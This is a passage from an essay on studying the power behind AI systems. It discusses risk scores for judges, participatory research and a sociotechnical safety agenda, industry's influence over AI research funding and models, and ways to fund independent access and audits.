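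Barabas (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, gives a reason for the change. Arrest records reflect where police direct their efforts, not how much crime each group commits. A score trained on arrests therefore partly measures police activity, but the court treats it as a fact about the defendant.

An unsigned document, *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, seems to describe the same team's work. The developers built a risk score for judges that predicts "Failure to Adhere" to the Constitution, a play on "Failure to Appear", the term for a defendant missing a court date. A judge fails to adhere if the bail decision leaves someone in jail for more than 48 hours. Given one decision that led to such a detention and one that did not, the score ranks the first as riskier 79% of the time. A widely used score for defendants gets 66.4% on the same kind of test.

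The document calls this a substantial improvement, but the two scores predict different things. Judges who always set high bail may be easier to predict than defendants who might miss a hearing. A judge could also fairly object that 48 hours in jail doesn't prove a breach of the Constitution, just as a defendant could object that an arrest doesn't prove a crime.

The document also shows the main practical obstacle to studying up. The developers had first planned to study trends in judges' bail decisions, but the study was paused after the state decided that using its own data to ask about judges was "too politically risky". *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) uses qualitative data from four large American criminal courts to examine how judges' concern for their courts' legitimacy affects their use of risk scores. This helps explain why the same score can have different effects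 in different places.

### Participatory research and the sociotechnical agenda

In participatory research, the people an AI system affects help choose the questions or design the study. The Uber drivers' workshop was a modest example. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) classify how people respond "from below" to harm from algorithms, and encourage researchers to support them.

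*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) argues for participation because people deserve a say in technology that shapes their lives, and because they often notice harm to their own group before anyone else does. It also warns of "democracy washing", in which a company gains respectability from a consultation that changes nothing. Lazar's objection that the company keeps the final decision applies here too. Participation can also bias a study, because drivers who are angry with Uber may want a particular answer. It would help if participants chose the questions and people with no stake in the answer did the measuring.

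Researchers could test whether a company's consultation gives participants any power over its decisions. The company would write down its plans before the consultation, and researchers would later count how often it changed them because participants disagreed. If it adopted only suggestions that matched its plans, the participants had no detectable power over it.

The agenda of Curtis and colleagues covers much more than participation. Its 15 proposals range from liability law to methods for interpreting what happens inside a model. They grew mostly out of discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and the contributors wanted to combine ideas from AI safety and AI ethics. Several proposals concern power directly. Curtis and colleagues propose experiments on which forms of public deliberation work best, but the chosen process must then have "real power and control" over decisions about AI.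 They also suggest a legal defence fund for whistleblowers and recommend setting up monitoring before accidents happen, because the way people and software interact can cause a failure even when neither is faulty alone.

Curtis and colleagues left out proposals without new research, such as creating public institutions or changing the structure of companies. This is reasonable for a research agenda, but a programme centred on power would at least study those structures, because they determine who can overrule whom. The agenda also mostly lists topics instead of hypotheses, so it is hard to tell which findings would make its supporters abandon a proposal. *Studying up* has a clearer target but covers a narrower range of questions. The benefits study could borrow from all three approaches by examining the agency, asking claimants which errors hurt them most, and collecting files before the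 score arrives.

### Who pays for the research

Many researchers who might study AI companies depend on them. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The Bulgarian news site Investor.bg, citing their figures, reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates went to work for companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

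Companies produced a similar share, 90%, of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2021 figure covers the largest models rather than notable ones, so the two figures don't show that industry's share has fallen.

Direct funding looks less one-sided. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. Industry's share reached 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9%. These are minimum figures, since researchers don't always name their funders and a company's own employees may have no grant to acknowledge.

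Dependence on companies' models may matter more. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model with open weights than otherwise similar papers. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were 1.1 points more likely to use one. One possible reason is that researchers can spend credits only on the company's platform, whereas they can run any model on their own hardware.

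The result for credits is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and among papers with complete data on authors' countries, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some researchers may also have applied for credits because they already wanted a closed model. The trend is clearer among papers from the Global South that used or built on AI models. The share relying on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4% in 2018–2022 to 10% in 2023–2025. Nobody can repeat that research if the company withdraws the model.

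Companies also control much of the data on their own effects, and can influence results without anyone faking anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two standards of evidence in research involving Meta. One internal study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 (the lower the p-value, the less likely chance is as an explanation). A later collaboration on the 2020 American election found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the collaboration treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the test used for well-being. The correction was good practice, and the problem is that Meta's researchers were less strict when they looked for benefits.

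A company can also fund honest researchers whose methods tend to produce results it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, corporate safety research already focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems after release, such as bias. Most of the studies proposed here concern what happens after release, so companies may be poor sponsors for them.

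Ahmed wants governments to build data centres for universities. According to Investor.bg, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, thinks this would give more power to the companies that own cloud infrastructure. Her objection is strong if governments rent the computers from Amazon or Microsoft. It is weaker if governments own the computers, though they would still have to buy the chips from a supplier.

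The four designs depend more on access to records than on computing power. A laptop could process the appeals data, but the agency has to release the files, and it may be as reluctant as the state that worried about research on its judges. A legal right of access for independent researchers would therefore help more than faster computers, provided that it protected claimants' privacy and let researchers publish whatever they found. Audits for hidden loyalties are the hardest to keep independent, because auditors need deep access to a developer's models. A regulator could charge all large developers a fee to fund the audits and assign the auditors itself, so that no company could choose or dismiss its own.
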